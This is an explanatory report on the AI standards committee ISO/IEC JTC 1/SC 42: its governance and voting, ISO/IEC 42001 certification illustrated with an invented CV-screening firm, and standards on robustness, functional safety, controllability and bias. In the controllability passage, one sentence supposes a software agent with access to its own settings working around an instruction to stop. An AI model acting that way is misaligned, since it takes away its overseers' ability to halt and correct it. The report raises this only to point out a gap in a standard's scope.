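# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: the international committee writing AI standards

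## What is SC 42, and who decides what it publishes?

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the committee that writes the general international standards on artificial intelligence (AI). Its documents define terms, describe how to test and manage AI systems, and set rules for the auditors who check organisations that build or use them. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are non-governmental bodies based in Geneva. Each has one member per country, called a "national body", such as ANSI for the United States or SAC for China. Both deal with computing, so they share a committee for it, JTC 1, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. The *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) describes JTC 1's field as information technology standards "applicable across domains".

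Neither ISO nor IEC can oblige anyone to follow a standard. A standard can become binding if, for example, a hospital writes it into a contract with a software supplier or a legislature refers to it in a statute. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these suit the purpose. A text debated by a few hundred specialists can therefore gain legal force in countries whose legislators never read it. This is the main reason it matters who the specialists are and who sends them.

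### Founding and structure

JTC 1 created SC 42 at its 2017 plenary meeting in Vladivostok and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. Delegates first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), they responded to comments from ISO's management board, partly with a resolution to include societal concerns in the programme of work. The management boards of ISO and IEC completed their approval that May, when SC 42 also took over JTC 1's existing big data projects.

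ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, runs the secretariat, which circulates documents and organises ballots. ANSI also runs the secretariat for JTC 1. Diab is still chair, and the term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

The drafting happens in working groups, each led by a convenor. Five belong to SC 42 alone. Six more are joint groups with other committees, for subjects where AI meets somebody else's field. A seventh, on the governance of AI, finished its one standard and disbanded in April 2022. The convenors' countries as of September 2025 were these:

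| Group | Subject | Partner committee | Convenor from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | none | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | none | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | none | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | none | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | none | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | Software engineering (SC 7) | United Kingdom, for both committees |
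| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | Health informatics (TC 215) | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Industrial systems (IEC SC 65A) | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | Language and terminology (TC 37) | France, with South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | Conformity assessment (CASCO) | Switzerland, with Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | Financial services (TC 68) | Ireland, with the United States |

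The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members, which must vote on drafts, and 16 observing members, which only follow the work. SC 42 had published 6 standards and was developing 22. By September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. In the year before that, it published 8 documents and started 17 projects, so it is taking on work about twice as fast as it finishes it.

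### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society, followed the ordinary route. In April 2022, SC 42 agreed to put a proposal for it to a ballot of national bodies. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, set out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO (2026) announced that a single edition for ISO and IEC would replace JTC 1's separate supplement from 5 October 2026, but ISO/IEC 42005 went through under the older text.

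Under that text, a new project needed the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that voted. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of them also had to commit experts to the work, which screens out projects that many countries would approve but none would help write. Experts in WG 1 then produced working drafts under a project editor, Peter Deussen of Germany. A committee draft went to the national bodies for comments, and the group had to resolve each one. Every national body, whether or not it belonged to SC 42, could then vote on the Draft International Standard. Such a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions do not count. A final draft must meet the same thresholds, though committees skip that stage when the previous ballot has led to no technical changes. ISO and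 IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025, three years after SC 42 agreed to the first ballot.

If all 49 participating members voted yes or no and nobody else voted, a draft would need at least 37 approvals, because 13 votes against would be more than a quarter of the total and would block it. With one vote each, no country could come close to passing or blocking a draft alone. Rules announced in 2026 change the count for joint groups by giving the participating members of every committee involved an equal vote on the later drafts.

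ISO/IEC 42005 is an *International Standard*, the type of document with the most demanding procedure. A *Technical Specification*, such as SC 42's document on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, is provisional. Committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full standard. It needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting. A *Technical Report*, such as SC 42's overview of the environmental effects of AI systems, provides information without setting requirements and needs only a simple majority.

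A document labelled an International Standard may set requirements or only offer guidance. ISO/IEC 42005 offers guidance, while ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 published two months later, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's standard for managing AI within an organisation. Someone who reads in a brochure that a product "follows an ISO standard on AI" therefore learns very little unless they know which kind of standard it is.

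### The shared vocabulary

SC 42 set up WG 1, the foundational group, at its first meeting and the other four working groups at its second and third. This order makes sense because standards for testing and auditing AI systems are of little use together if they define "AI system" differently. Later documents do draw on the common text. For instance, the specification on explainability takes its description of an AI system's life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989.

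That standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, appeared in 2022. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for a given set of human-defined objectives. The definition doesn't specify a technique, so a set of hand-written rules can qualify as well as a neural network. Because the definition is so broad, SC 42 doesn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes, but readers need other documents to identify which systems deserve more scrutiny.

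ISO/IEC 23053, also from 2022, adds a framework for systems that learn from data. It divides each system into the task, the model, the data and the software tools, and sorts learning methods into supervised, unsupervised, reinforcement and related kinds. It also describes a pipeline from acquiring and preparing data through training and validation to deployment and operation. With these shared stages, an auditor and a developer who disagree about where something went wrong can at least refer to the same stage.

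Both texts came out months before ChatGPT. SC 42 responded with amendments for generative AI, which the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists among the committee's extensions of existing work. Delegates meeting in Seoul in April 2024 gave the vocabulary amendment a 36-month timetable, with publication due on 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024), nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

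### Who has influence

Each participating member has one vote, so Luxembourg formally counts for as much as the United States. But the decisive ballots come only after somebody has chosen the subject, written the first draft and chaired two or three years of meetings about it. An editor cannot simply impose a text, because the group has to agree on how to answer comments. Still, everyone else has to argue for changes to the editor's draft, and any passage nobody objects to stays in.

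The clearest public evidence of how projects begin is from the committee's October 2024 meeting in Versailles, where delegates agreed to launch ballots on six new projects. All six went to ballot, although national bodies objected to five of them, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The United Kingdom and the United States each opposed four, and Australia and Germany each opposed two. The nominated editors came from India (three projects), China, Japan and Korea. A year later, SC 42 counted among its new areas of work two projects that both the United Kingdom and the United States had opposed: a framework for describing machine learning models, with a Chinese editor, and guidance on the quality of generative AI's output, with an Indian editor.

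Worry about too many overlapping documents would explain the pattern of objections at least as well as a contest between the West and China. The record gives little support for the contest explanation, since the resolutions give no reasons for the objections and three of the four projects that the United States opposed had Indian editors. That year, SC 42 said it was a challenge to expand its programme while still finishing projects well, and it later set up a group on good practice for new proposals.

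Editors of existing projects are distributed differently. At Versailles, SC 42 reappointed editors for 27 documents. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supplied four editors each, Korea three, and the United States, China, India and Canada two each. The German editors' documents included the amendment to the vocabulary, the impact assessment standard and the rules for certifiers, which are among the texts that other documents and outside auditors rely on most.

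Convenorships tend to stay with the same country. ISO/IEC JTC 1's (2024) lists of present and former officers show convenors from only one country for each of WG 2, WG 3, WG 4 and WG 5, even where the person changed. Only WG 1's convenorship has since moved, from Canada to Ireland. However, when a term ends, the committee manager must call for candidates for at least six weeks, and members vote if there is more than one, according to extracts from the 2026 rules that Japan's standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), circulated.

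Cost also limits participation, because ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write standards. Employers, governments or the experts themselves do. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them online. Remote attendance saves the airfare but not the working time, and SC 42 has acknowledged "call fatigue" as a problem. With 61 projects open, a country that can afford only two or three specialists has to let most drafts pass without comment, so its final vote is much less informed than Germany's, though it counts equally.

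#### American, Chinese and European positions

The United States treats standards as a matter for industry. ANSI is private, and companies supply much of the expertise, though federal agencies also take part. The federal government has nonetheless become warier of what other countries do in standards bodies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies had influenced international AI governance efforts by trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Within SC 42, the United States holds the chair and the secretariat and leads the data group, but has a modest role in drafting. The chair and the secretariat are supposed to act neutrally, so they help the United States mostly by giving it early knowledge and some say over the timetable.

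In China the state plays a more direct part. The national committee that mirrors SC 42's work held a three-day meeting in December 2025 with more than 400 representatives of government, industry and academia. An official from the industry ministry opened it by setting out the ministry's priorities, according to *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025*, a report by SESEC, the office through which European standards bodies follow Chinese standardisation. Leading international standards is an explicit aim. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, described a shift from active participation to leadership.

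On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 foundational and 49 for particular sectors, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The figure does not measure China's influence in SC 42, because the sectoral standards largely belong to other committees. Fifteen technical bodies worked on them, and they cover smart cities, factories, logistics and water supply. The foundational group includes human-computer interaction, which has its own JTC 1 subcommittee. Some of the 78 are also unfinished. 人民日报海外版's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, includes among its examples a smart-warehousing guide and a smart-city standard that have only been approved as projects.

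Even if all 29 foundational standards belonged to SC 42, they would make up less than a third of the 101 documents that the committee had published or was working on in September 2025. The real share must be lower. But the Chinese effort does have many people, with nearly 400 Chinese experts registered for AI work across ISO and IEC, according to the same *People's Daily* article.

Europe's national bodies vote separately, while the European Commission and the European Parliament hold liaison seats. Europeans nevertheless lead seven of the eleven active groups on SC 42's side, counting Britain and Switzerland, and edited 11 of the 27 documents on the Versailles list. Judged by who leads the groups and edits the documents, Europe has more influence than China or the United States. The European Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy sought a leading role for Europe in global standards.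 Europe also has a practical reason to take part, since its own committee, JTC 21, is writing standards for the EU's AI law and can develop some of them jointly with SC 42.

#### Capture and the consensus rule

The voting rules make it very hard for a government acting alone to take over the committee. ISO and IEC also ask for more than a majority. They ask for consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, as Versailles showed, but a committee must try to reconcile objections before it counts votes. This rule is better at stopping a bad clause than at limiting the number of documents. A country with enough staff can keep proposing projects, and each one takes up everybody else's attention.

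Company influence is harder to judge, because the public lists of officers and editors give each person's country but not their employer. Two experts from different national bodies may work for the same multinational, and outsiders cannot tell from these lists. Giving each country one vote does not protect against company influence, since a firm with offices in ten countries can have staff in ten delegations. Nothing in the published record shows that this has skewed an SC 42 standard, but the record is too thin to rule it out. Publishing affiliations would be an easy way to fill that gap.

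The formal counterweight is the liaison system, which lets outside organisations read drafts, comment on them and send experts. ISO lists 28 such organisations for SC 42. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have belonged since at least 2020, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law takes part at working-group level. The list also includes MedTech Europe, the Cloud Security Alliance and the World Economic Forum, so it represents the public interest less than one might hope. None of the 28 can vote, but a liaison can propose projects, and SC 42 has adopted one proposed by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. When a trade union or consumer group loses an argument over a draft, it needs a national body to take up the objection and vote on it, and national bodies, too, hear most often from the people who can afford to attend their meetings.

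## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and the European body CEN approved the same text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard in March 2026. Any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader to a ministry, can apply it. Only the organisation can meet the standard, not its products.

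ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same clause numbers and headings as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a firm that already follows one of these can extend its existing procedures. Larkfield, an invented company used as an example here, has 60 staff, 25 of whom work on a tool that scores job applicants' CVs and shows employers the top fifth. Larkfield trained the tool on employers' past hiring decisions.

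### Scope and leadership

Under clause 4, Larkfield must work out its role (developer, provider, user or several of these), which laws apply to it and whether climate change is relevant to its work. It must identify the parties with an interest in the tool, such as employers and applicants, and decide which of their requirements the management system will address. Then it records what the management system covers. Larkfield includes the CV tool and leaves out its sales team's chatbot.

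If this boundary includes only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part. A large group can therefore get a certificate for one division without involving its chief executive.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for adopting an AI policy, providing resources and assigning roles. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the AI management system. Larkfield's managing director approves a short policy that makes fair treatment of applicants an objective, and puts the head of product in charge of the system.

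### Assessing risk

Clause 6 contains most of the substantive requirements. Larkfield must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, then identify, analyse and rank its risks against them. One risk is that the tool may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with career gaps, many of them women returning to work after caring for children. Larkfield judges this both serious and likely, which puts it above the level of risk the firm has decided to accept.

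The standard lets the organisation choose its method for managing risk. ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document from 2023, offers one by applying ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. An organisation first sets the scope and its risk criteria. It then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, and treats those it does not accept. It consults people, monitors results and keeps records throughout.

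ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds notes on AI where its drafters saw a need. The European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), has no AI-specific guidance for the first three of ISO 31000's eight principles. For the fourth, on involving stakeholders, it advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation, because AI can affect so many people. To follow this advice, Larkfield would have to talk to applicants as well as to the employers who pay it.

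Under ISO 31000's definition, if Larkfield's only objective were to increase sales, harm to applicants would count as a risk only when it threatened those sales. ISO/IEC 42001 reduces this problem by requiring firms to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges that other standards use "risk" to mean only possible harm, as the EU AI Act does, and that the difference often causes confusion.

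Many American firms start instead from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. It has four functions, which correspond roughly to parts of ISO 31000:

| NIST function | Nearest part of ISO 31000 | Larkfield's work |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership, roles and resources | Adopts a policy and puts someone in charge |
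| Map | Context and risk identification | Describes who uses the tool and spots the career-gap risk |
| Measure | Risk analysis and evaluation | Tests how far a gap lowers an applicant's chances |
| Manage | Risk treatment, monitoring and review | Retrains the model and watches the results |

Larkfield could use much the same records for both. NIST makes measurement a separate function and ties it to characteristics such as fairness and reliability, whereas ISO 31000 describes analysis in general terms because it covers every kind of risk. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable level of risk.

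### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Larkfield must now choose controls, which are measures for treating a risk. It must then compare them with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any necessary ones.

| Area of Annex A | Number of controls | Example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy every year |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Giving staff a way to report concerns |
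| Resources | 5 | Recording the data, tools and people behind the model |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing the tool's effects on applicants |
| Life cycle | 9 | Testing the tool before each release |
| Data | 5 | Recording where the past hiring decisions came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Letting applicants report unfair results |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Setting rules for how staff use the tool |
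| Third parties and customers | 3 | Dividing duties between Larkfield and employers |

To address the career-gap risk, Larkfield picks the control on verification and validation, which requires it to document its tests and the criteria for using them. It writes 200 CVs in two versions, identical except that one has an 18-month gap, and runs both against the same pool of applications. Larkfield will release a model only if the CVs with gaps reach the shortlist at least 90% as often as the others. The current model shortlists 40 of the CVs without gaps and 28 of those with them, a ratio of 70%, so Larkfield holds it back. The retrained model shortlists 40 and 37, a ratio of 92.5%, and passes.

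The firm records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or omission. A firm can omit a control from Annex A if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no external rule requires it, and it can add controls of its own. Larkfield leaves out the control on using AI systems as their documentation intends, arguing that employers operate the tool. An auditor who learned that Larkfield's support team runs searches for small customers would probably reject that argument.

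Clauses 4 to 10 apply in full, whichever controls the statement leaves out. If Larkfield omitted all four controls on impact assessment, clause 6 would still require it to carry out an impact assessment. Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice. Larkfield must consider this guidance but does not have to justify departing from it.

### The impact assessment

The impact assessment starts with the people the tool affects, while a risk assessment can easily focus too much on the firm's own interests. Larkfield must examine the consequences of the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies, and use the results in its risk assessment.

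ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on how to do this. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and it includes a template. Following this guidance, Larkfield describes the tool, its data and the places where employers will use it. The company identifies applicants as the people directly affected, and access to work as the main thing at stake. It lists faster replies as a benefit and unfair rejection as a harm. It also expects busy employers to treat a low score as a final decision, although it built the tool to help recruiters decide. Larkfield therefore adds a screen that shows recruiters a random sample of low-scoring CVs.

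ISO/IEC 42001 requires Larkfield to document the results, but the firm decides whether it is appropriate to share them and with whom, so applicants may never see them.

### Operation, internal audit and improvement

Clause 7 covers support, including competent staff and controlled records. Clause 8 requires Larkfield to carry out its plans, check that the controls work, and repeat both assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes a significant change. Larkfield must also control relevant outside services, including the cloud service that hosts the model.

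Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits by impartial auditors and regular reviews by top management. Suppose Larkfield's internal auditor discovers that engineers released an update in March without running the career-gap test. That is a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a requirement. Clause 10 requires the firm to correct the problem, deal with its consequences, find its cause and check for similar cases. Larkfield tests the update, finds that the deadline had left no time for the test, and changes its release software so that nobody can publish a model without a recorded test result.

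### How an outside audit works

A firm can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If Larkfield wants one, it hires a certification body, because ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. Ideally that body holds *accreditation*, an official finding that it is competent and impartial. The British, Dutch and American accreditation bodies have accredited BSI, the British Standards Institution, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

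NSAI, the Irish standards authority, describes a two-stage audit. In stage 1, auditors review the documents, the scope, management's commitment and the initial design of the controls, and point out gaps. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice and meets the standard. Shorter surveillance audits follow, typically every year, with recertification every three years.

For the career-gap risk, an auditor would ask for the risk entry, the test plan and the reasoning behind the 90% criterion. The auditor would also ask for the results for each release, the record of the model that failed and the manager's written acceptance of the remaining risk. Talking to the engineers is just as important, because someone could document a test that nobody ran.

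ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies, requires each auditor to have four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI systems and at least 24 hours of relevant training (ISO/IEC, 2025). A team leader normally needs experience of three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but for up to two years after 2025, three audits against the information security standard can count instead. Some early teams may therefore have leaders who know security audits much better than AI.

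Certification bodies may not advise their clients on AI management, carry out those clients' internal audits, or outsource the certification audit. These rules matter because the firms being judged pay the certifier. BSI and NSAI, which represent their countries in ISO, vote on the standards and also earn money by certifying firms against them.

ISO/IEC 42006 also contains rules for calculating audit time. NSAI starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, which would be 25 at Larkfield, and adjusts for factors such as complexity, sensitive uses and third parties. The starting figure is the same whether a tool screens five thousand applicants or five million, as long as the same number of people work on it.

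Auditors might not see the code or data. Before the audit, the client must report any relevant material that it will not show because it is confidential. The standard gives examples such as source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If not, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.

### What certificates cover, and how many there are

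Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and make clear that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Larkfield can advertise that its management system is certified, but it cannot put a certification label on the CV tool. A careful customer would ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

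Amazon's cloud business shows how specific a scope can be. In November 2024 AWS announced a certificate covering four services:

- Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models;
- Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant;
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents;
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

Amazon Rekognition, the company's image and face analysis service, was not on the list, though a customer who read only that AWS was certified could easily assume it was. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, meaning the auditors reported no failures to meet the standard. On its sales page, BSI promotes the certificate of its client Miro, a software company, without naming the products or activities covered.

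There is no good figure for worldwide uptake of ISO/IEC 42001. A published summary of ISO's 2024 survey of certificates covers 16 standards, including ISO 9001 with 1,474,118 certificates and ISO/IEC 27001 with 96,709, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The survey may also be incomplete for the standards it covers. The ISO 9001 total rose by 636,140 in a year, close to the 651,851 Chinese certificates in the 2024 count, so the previous survey probably missed most Chinese certificates. BSI says it is working with more than 100 organisations towards certification, but they may not all have a certificate.

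### Colorado's law

EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from Estonia's standards body, explains that the standard does not replace the law. But Colorado gave the standard legal weight in its 2024 act on high-risk AI, which covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The act would clearly have covered Larkfield's tool.

The act required businesses using such systems to have a reasonable risk management programme, and named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework among the criteria for judging it. It also offered a defence to a business that found a violation, for example through its own testing, and corrected it, provided that the business otherwise complied with one of these frameworks or an equivalent. A certificate could have served as evidence of this compliance but would not have been conclusive.

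In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, while debate over its content continued. A firm hoping to rely on this defence should therefore check the current statute before paying for an audit.

### Process and outcome

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that it certifies a process and sets no limit on what an AI system may do, and the text supports this. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, and none contains a numerical threshold. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, release criteria and acceptable error rates, and its own managers approve the risk that remains. Other SC 42 documents describe tests of models, but ISO/IEC 42001 makes only one SC 42 document part of its requirements, the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989.

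If a competitor set its release criterion at 65%, it could sell the model that Larkfield held back, and both firms could hold the same certificate. An auditor would have some grounds to object, because that criterion fits badly with a policy promising fair treatment and may conflict with discrimination law that the firm has listed as applicable. Some controls also require results, such as data that meets the firm's own quality requirements. But auditing firms against their own commitments favours those that promise little, because an auditor has less to hold them to.

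The same applies to a company that develops powerful general-purpose models. It has to consider foreseeable misuse, which would include help with cyberattacks. It then decides for itself which tests to run and what result would stop a release.

Thresholds would not prevent every kind of harm, however. Larkfield had a good test in March, but its engineers skipped it to meet a deadline. Applicants' complaints might also have gone to a sales inbox that nobody read. Clear responsibilities, internal audits and a working complaints channel address such failures, which are common in all kinds of organisations. Tests of outcomes are also immature. ISO/IEC 42001 has to cover CV tools, cancer screening and warehouse robots, and specialists often disagree about what to measure, let alone what the pass mark should be. Any single threshold written into the standard in 2023 would have been arbitrary for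 most of its users.

These are good reasons to have a management standard, but its certificate is still not evidence that a product is fair or safe. Requiring firms to publish their release criteria and test results would provide some of that evidence without setting a universal threshold. Customers could then see that Larkfield requires 90% and its competitor 65%.

The certifiers' promotional material does not show whether certification changes how firms behave. NSAI promises better risk management and BSI promises stronger customer confidence, but neither supports this with figures on incidents, complaints or error rates. Careful firms are more likely to apply for certification, so a convincing study would follow certified firms and similar uncertified ones from before certification until well afterwards. AWS's clean surveillance audit shows that its management system met the standard,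 but it does not show whether the four services cause less harm than they did before.

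## How do SC 42's technical standards treat robustness, data, bias and safety?

Larkfield had to design its own career-gap test. SC 42's technical documents describe methods a firm could use instead.

### Robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as intended when its inputs or conditions change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys existing methods, which are statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2 deals with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO listed its voting as closed.

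Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) sets out a method in which engineers describe the network as a mathematical function, state a requirement precisely and use a tool to check it. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The usual requirement is *local robustness*, which means that the network assigns the same class to a known input and to every input within a set distance of it. In the standard's example, a network correctly labels a picture as a car, and engineers check that it gives the same label when they rotate the picture by up to 5 degrees.

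A very small network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two internal units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's predicted class stays the same as long as the score h1 + h2 − 1.5 is positive. For the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 both equal 1, so the score is 0.5.

A simple technique called interval bounds finds the lowest value each unit can take when each input moves by up to e, then adds these values together. When e = 0.1, x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and so is x1 + x2. The score is therefore at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, which is still positive and so proves robustness to changes of this size.

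| Each input may move by | Lowest score from interval bounds | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

At 0.2 the network is robust, but the bound is negative and so doesn't prove it. The calculation assumes that both units can reach their lowest values together, but h1 is lowest when x2 is 0.2 and h2 is lowest when x2 is −0.2. In this region x2 cancels out, so the two units always add up to 2 × x1 and the true minimum is 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1. At 0.3 the class can change, for example at (0.7, 0), but the interval bounds alone can't distinguish this case from the case at 0.2.

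Logicians call such a method *sound but incomplete*. It never certifies a network that isn't robust, but it fails to certify some that are. A more exact method would track both units at once and settle the case at 0.2, but it would need more computation, and the amount needed rises steeply with the size of the network. ISO/IEC acknowledge this scaling problem, though they maintain that formal methods apply to all types of neural network.

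Even a successful proof covers only inputs close to one chosen input, so a result for one photograph of a car does not apply to a different photograph. Engineers can also try to prove a global property, which holds for all possible inputs. This is easier when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, because engineers can then specify which values are realistic.

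The standard provides the method, but its user decides what counts as passing. A supplier that chose a distance of 0.1 could truthfully advertise a proof of robustness for the small network above, even though the network would be unsuitable for a customer who needed 0.3.

### Sampling instead of proof

Statistical methods suit networks that are too large for proofs. The draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), includes methods that estimate how often a network fails within a region. If the inputs of the small network may move by 0.26, it fails wherever x1 is 0.75 or less, which is about 1.9% of the region. A tester who tried 100 random points would find no failure about one time in seven.

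If the developer had set the acceptable failure rate at 5%, this network would pass, but at 1% it would fail. Under the draft, a system that meets its threshold "shall be considered robust" in that respect. An organisation must set its thresholds before the assessment, taking account of the task and good practice, and must justify them in writing. This stops it from choosing the pass mark after seeing the final results. But an organisation that sets no threshold at the outset may set one during development, in light of the system's baseline performance, which makes it tempting to choose an easy target.

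Random sampling is also a poor way to measure resistance to attacks, because an attacker looks for the 1.9% on purpose. The draft devotes only a short paragraph to attacks, in which it recommends measuring how often a system errs when testers deliberately search for damaging changes of a limited size.

The draft covers unfamiliar conditions more thoroughly. For example, Austrians may use a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, and its developer can measure how much accuracy drops. For text, testers can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to a social media post, and see whether the output changes. Larkfield could do the same with misspelt job titles.

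### AI in safety functions

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand comes near. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report, covers AI in functional safety. According to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, the online shop iTeh's catalogue of the committee's documents, the report's scope includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

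TR 5469 sorts these uses into levels. A warehouse with mobile robots could contain all of them:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works within the safety-related system | A neural network watches a camera and stops a robot when a person is near |
| B | Helps engineers develop that system | An AI tool writes code for the emergency stop |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends robots past people more often, so a conventional stop sensor has to act more often |
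| D | Lies outside it and cannot affect it | A separate program forecasts stock |

Levels A and B each have two grades, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify the additional methods needed. Nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods for class III. A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in class I, while a large language model that decides when to stop an industrial press would probably be in class III.

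The committee deserves credit for including class III, since a supplier would much rather hear that every technology has a route to approval. The practical response is to keep class III AI outside the safety function and surround it with something simpler. For example, a laser scanner can stop a robot two metres from a person, however strange the robot's plan is. This works because distance is easy to measure, but nobody has an equally simple sensor for bad medical advice or harmful code.

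As a Technical Report, TR 5469 sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with examples. SC 42 agreed to launch a ballot on the requirements in April 2023. In June 2026 all three parts were committee drafts whose comment period had closed, so each still had to pass at least one ballot.

### Handing control to a person

ISO/IEC TS 8200, also from 2024, is about *controllability*, which means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in what a system is doing. According to iTeh, its scope includes how to observe the system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, how to react to uncertainty during the transfer, and how to check that all this works.

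An automated lorry at 90 km/h travels 25 metres a second. If the driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, the lorry covers 200 metres. Its designers have to decide how it should behave over that distance, and what it should do if the driver never responds. The most useful idea here is to treat the handover as a process that takes time, because a human supervisor offers little protection if the handover takes longer than the emergency allows.

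The specification's stated scope does not mention systems that work around an instruction to stop, as a software agent with access to its own settings might.

### Bias

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a Technical Report from 2021, describes ways to measure bias in AI systems. One of its metrics is *equality of opportunity*, which compares how often people who deserve a favourable result get one in each group. Larkfield could apply it to 200 real applicants whom experienced recruiters have also assessed:

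| | No career gap | Career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable, according to recruiters | 25 | 40 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 20 | 20 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 15 | 16 |

The tool shortlists 60% of suitable applicants without a gap (15 of 25) but only 40% of those with one (16 of 40). The difference of 20 percentage points suggests that the tool undervalues people with gaps.

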